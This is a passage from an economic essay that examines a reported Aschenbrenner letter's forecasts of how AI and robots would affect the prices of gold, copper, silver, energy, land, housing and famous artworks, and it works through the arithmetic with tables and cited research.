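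So making gold this way could be profitable if the fusion plant worked, but no commercial fusion plant exists. Matching the output of today's gold mines would take about 785 of these plants, with a combined capacity twice that of all the world's nuclear power stations. The gold may also contain radioactive isotopes, and Marathon thinks owners might have to store it for 14 to 18 years before it was completely safe to handle. Gold made in 2032 might then reach jewellers in the late 2040s.

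Mercury would run short as well. Only about 10% of natural mercury is mercury-198, so those 785 plants would use up the mercury-198 in nearly 40,000 tonnes of natural mercury a year, at least 20 times what the world mines. Known mercury resources of about 600,000 tonnes could yield 60,000 tonnes of gold, enough to lower the price by about 21%. Longer exposure to neutrons could also turn some heavier isotopes into mercury-198, but even if every atom of those resources became gold, the price would fall by only about 73%.

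Without asteroid mining, gold could become noticeably cheaper over a couple of decades, mainly because of robot mines. It is very unlikely to become plentiful, especially in the early 2030s.

### Copper, silver and energy

Cheap robots would make most other raw materials cheaper to extract, but building the robots, and the data centres that run their software, would also raise demand for those materials. In 2026 the increase in demand was much easier to see than the cheaper extraction.

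Copper passed $13,000 a tonne for the first time in January, partly because of AI, but also because of accidents at mines and stockpiling ahead of possible American tariffs. That month the research firm S&P Global projected that yearly copper demand would grow from 28 million tonnes in 2025 to 42 million in 2040, partly because of data centres.

The robots need little copper. If each contained five kilograms, making 100 million a year would take half a million tonnes, less than 2% of current demand. Data centres need far more, at roughly 27 tonnes per megawatt. The next table naively extrapolates the letter's figures for operating computing capacity, which grew fifteenfold in two years.

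| Year | Capacity | Copper for the capacity added in two years | Electricity used per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 7.5 GW | 0.2 million tonnes | 66 TWh |
| 2028 | 112 GW | 2.8 million tonnes | 990 TWh |
| 2030 | 1,690 GW | 43 million tonnes | 14,800 TWh |

The AI boom in the bottom row would take about three-quarters of the copper the world now uses in two years, and nearly half of its electricity. Growth will almost certainly slow before then, but anyone who expects a boom near this size should expect copper to become expensive before it becomes cheap.

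AI is increasing demand for copper, but other new technology is already adding to the supply. In January 2026 Amazon agreed to buy copper for its data centres from an Arizona mine where Rio Tinto uses bacteria to release metal from ore that is otherwise hard to process.

Silver passed $100 an ounce for the first time in January, before falling sharply. Solar panels and electronics use a lot of it, so a race to build power stations and data centres raises demand. Supply responds slowly because most silver is a by-product of mines that mainly produce other metals. Cheap robot copper mines would therefore also yield more silver, regardless of demand for it. Buyers can adapt too. The Chinese solar manufacturer LONGi announced in January that it would start replacing silver with copper in its cells, which eases the silver shortage but adds slightly to the copper shortage.

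Energy may be the hardest of the three to make plentiful quickly. Goldman (2026) reported for Fortune in March that AI data centres are straining American power grids and competing for electricity. Aschenbrenner predicted this, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, which compares his 2024 essay with later events, finds his forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. 晓静 reports that his fund has invested accordingly, in companies such as Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, and the data-centre company Fluidstack.

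A shortage of energy would also affect gold. According to 虎嗅, the letter compares what different businesses earn per kilowatt-hour. Gold mining uses very roughly 1,700 kilowatt-hours of fuel and electricity per ounce, so its earnings can be compared with the letter's figures.

| Use of one kilowatt-hour | Income |
| --- | --- |
| Bitcoin mining | $0.15 |
| Gold mining after a 90% fall in the price | $0.22 |
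| OpenAI | $1.30 |
| Gold mining at today's price | $2.20 |
| Anthropic | $2.70 |

Gold miners can compete for energy at today's price, but after a 90% fall they would earn little more from it than Bitcoin miners. If electricity were still scarce, its owners would do better to sell it to an AI company, and gold production would stop growing long before the price fell that far. (虎嗅 objects that the AI figures will drop, because the price of AI output falls every quarter.)

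High prices for raw materials tend to prompt changes that eventually lower them. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals, including copper, would be cheaper after inflation in 1990. Simon won on all five, even though the world's population grew by about 800 million. He was somewhat lucky in his choice of decade, but miners had also opened new mines and manufacturers had found substitutes. Robots could speed up both changes.

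### What stays scarce when machines do all the work

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue that whatever is essential but hard to improve may limit growth. As machines make other things cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on what machines can't make cheaper. Farming has already become so productive that food, which nobody can live without, takes only a small part of a rich country's spending.

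Human labour may not stay scarce. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) models an economy in which computing power can do all the work that growth depends on. Wages then depend on how much computing it would take to replace a worker, and nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computers. But more computers can be built, so their owners earn high returns only while chips or electricity are in short supply.

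That leaves things in fixed supply, such as land. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in a 2017 paper on AI and inequality that such factors could take much of the gain from automation. How much depends on how easily machines can substitute for land:

land's income / machines' income = k × (machines / land)^((1 − σ) / σ)

Here k depends on the starting shares, and σ measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose land starts with 5% of all income, and robots multiply the number of machines by 100.

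| Substituting machines for land | Total output | Land's share | Land's income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard (σ = 0.5) | × 17 | 84% | × 282 |
| Moderate (σ = 1) | × 79 | 5% | × 79 |
| Easy (σ = 2) | × 91 | 0.5% | × 9.5 |

Landowners get richer in every row, even where their share of the economy shrinks to almost nothing. The model leaves out a lot, including human workers and higher interest rates. Higher rates would lower the price of land that earns a given rent. Still, the model makes a general collapse in land values look unlikely in a boom as large as the one Aschenbrenner expects.

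Manidis and Roberts (2026) offer a different answer in *The Commanding Heights*, which is an essay rather than an economic model. They expect lasting wealth to go to those who hold scarce positions that AI has to pass through to be useful. They compare this to the railways, where the great fortunes went to men who never built a locomotive. Aschenbrenner would probably reply that a superintelligence could build a way around most such positions. According to 虎嗅, he expects it to get around even ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing chips.

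Landymore mentions a report that Aschenbrenner plans to save up to buy galaxies. If the report is accurate, he agrees with the economists at least about land.

### Would robots make property cheap?

财联社 reports that Aschenbrenner's letter attributes the high price of a New York skyscraper to its location and the quality of the building. He expects robots to make the building cheap to replace and the location to lose some of its value as industry leaves the cities.

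The first part relies on the replacement-cost principle, which applies to the building but not the land under it. Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger found in *No Price Like Home* (2017) that rising land prices, rather than construction costs, explain about 80% of the increase in house prices in 14 rich countries since the Second World War.

Suppose a city home is worth $1 million, of which the building accounts for $400,000, and robots cut the cost of building by 75%. The effect on the home's price depends mainly on whether the city lets people build more homes.

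| | Before | City allows no extra homes | Builders pass on the saving | City also loses half its appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building | $400,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Land | $600,000 | $900,000 | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| Home | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $700,000 | $400,000 |

If planning rules keep the number of homes from growing, buyers still compete for the same ones and pay the same price, even if robots could build a tower in a week. The landowner then keeps the whole saving, because a plot is worth what the finished home sells for minus the cost of building it. Cheap construction would therefore make land more expensive in such a city.

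Where cities permit building, land is less scarce than it seems. Taller buildings fit more homes on a plot, and Singapore has expanded its land area by about a quarter through filling in the sea. Cheap robots could build many more tall buildings and reclaim much more land.

The last column of the table depends on the letter's other claim, that industry will leave the cities, but most of it already has. New York had around a million factory jobs in 1950 and has fewer than 100,000 now, and its land became far more valuable as offices replaced the factories. Detroit had little to replace its car factories, so many of its houses sold for much less than they cost to build. This can happen because replacement cost limits how high a price can rise, but not how far it can fall.

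AI replacing office workers is therefore a bigger danger to New York than robots moving factories to the desert. If bankers and lawyers no longer have to live near their jobs, or no longer have jobs, Manhattan would lose one of the main reasons for its high rents. It would still have restaurants, theatres and other people, which may matter more to rich residents who don't work. A remote office park has none of these, so it looks much more exposed.

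东方财富网 notes that many commodity strategists think a crash in technology shares would send investors into gold and property, raising the prices of both. Aschenbrenner predicts that gold will fall, but he is describing a future in which AI succeeds, while the strategists are describing one in which it disappoints investors. If AI succeeds as the letter expects, homes in cities that restrict building might still do well, while ordinary buildings on plentiful land would probably get much cheaper.

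### Why the *Mona Lisa* might keep its value

According to 财联社, Aschenbrenner calls the *Mona Lisa* perhaps the best asset he can think of to buy and hold, because it would still be a historical object in a world where robots can build skyscrapers. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, goes further and reports that he predicts famous masterpieces will gain value.

People have been able to copy the *Mona Lisa* for centuries. An early copy, known as the Hekking *Mona Lisa*, sold for €2.9 million in 2021, a high price for a copy. An insurer valued the original at $100 million in 1962, or about $1 billion in today's money. Posters of it cost a few dollars, and if anything they have made the original more famous. Buyers of such a painting pay for its history, including the fact that Leonardo painted it, which a robot couldn't reproduce even if it copied every brushstroke.

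A painting's value then depends on what people believe about its past. Leonardo's *Salvator Mundi* sold for £45 in 1958, when experts thought it was a copy, and for $450 million in 2017, after several had attributed it to him. Some experts still doubt that he painted it. Robots and AI might produce forgeries that fool experts, which would lower the value of paintings with gaps in their records. The *Mona Lisa* is safer than most because its history since it entered the French royal collection is well known, apart from the two years after it was stolen in 1911.

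The price of a unique object also depends on how rich its potential buyers are. *Art and Money* (2011), by William Goetzmann, Luc Renneboog and Christophe Spaenjers, compares more than two centuries of British art prices with incomes. When the share of income going to the richest 0.1% of people rose by one percentage point, art prices rose by about 14%. If AI raised that share by five points, art prices would nearly double by this rule, though nobody has tested the rule on anything like an AI boom.

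Art prices can also fall when buyers lose wealth. Japanese buyers paid record prices for Impressionist paintings in the late 1980s, and when Japan's property and share prices collapsed, the art market fell with them. But worldwide art sales fell from about $68 billion in 2022 to $57.5 billion in 2024, even though technology shares rose strongly in 2023 and 2024. Newly rich AI investors may prefer to own something other than art.

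The *Mona Lisa* is also an example chosen with hindsight, after 500 years of fame. Most paintings of its age are lost or worth little, and an investor today would have to guess which objects people will admire later. Art as a whole earned about 4% a year above inflation from 1957 to 2007, by Renneboog and Spaenjers's estimate, before insurance and auction fees. An investor who expected a 7% real interest rate during an AI boom could do better with short-term bonds.

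Aschenbrenner is right to distinguish gold from the *Mona Lisa*, since more gold can be obtained at some cost while nobody can make another original of the painting. Being irreplaceable doesn't guarantee a high price, however, because a child's drawings are also irreplaceable and usually sell for little.

### $500 trillion destroyed and $500 trillion created

The letter predicts that AI will destroy about $500 trillion of wealth and create at least as much. 虎嗅 objects that the two amounts nearly cancel out, so the letter is forecasting a transfer of wealth more than a rise in prosperity. The wealth would move from companies with protected businesses to investors who collect income while computing is scarce.

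The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out the effect of abundance on prices. In a hypothetical town with 100 houses worth $1 million each, robots build 900 more, and the price falls to $100,000. The original owners lose $90 million and the new houses are worth $90 million, so the total is still $100 million. But the town now has ten times as many houses, so people can have far more even when the net gain in dollars is zero.

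The size of the loss is harder to accept. US companies outside finance are worth $77 trillion, of which the letter counts only $28 trillion as physical assets and $5 trillion as intellectual property on their balance sheets. If investors paid only for the physical assets, these companies would lose $49 trillion, or 64% of their value. That is about a tenth of the loss in the letter.

Reaching $500 trillion takes losses almost everywhere. The values below are round estimates for the whole world, and the falls are deliberately severe.

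| Asset | Value now | Assumed fall | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Property | $390 trillion | 60% | $234 trillion |
| Shares | $150 trillion | 60% | $90 trillion |
| Bonds | $150 trillion | 50% | $75 trillion |
| Gold | $27 trillion | 90% | $24 trillion |
| Total | $717 trillion | | $423 trillion |

Even with these falls, the total is $77 trillion short of the letter's figure. That figure might include wealth that the boom first creates and later destroys, such as the value of chip companies at their peak. Otherwise, property prices, including land prices, would have to collapse to make up the difference, and the economists' models make that doubtful. Gold accounts for only about 5% of the $500 trillion, so the letter's wider argument would hold almost unchanged if asteroid mining never happened.

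Many of these prices would depend on who receives the new wealth. If it goes to a few owners of AI companies, famous paintings and the best city plots could become very expensive. If governments spread it widely, more of the money would go to ordinary homes and perhaps to gold jewellery. That same week, the Chinese game developer Feng Ji (冯骥) proposed spreading it through a dividend for every citizen. Musk has predicted that money will stop mattering by 2036. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla agreed, but "only if the politics permits this great abundance", as quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*.
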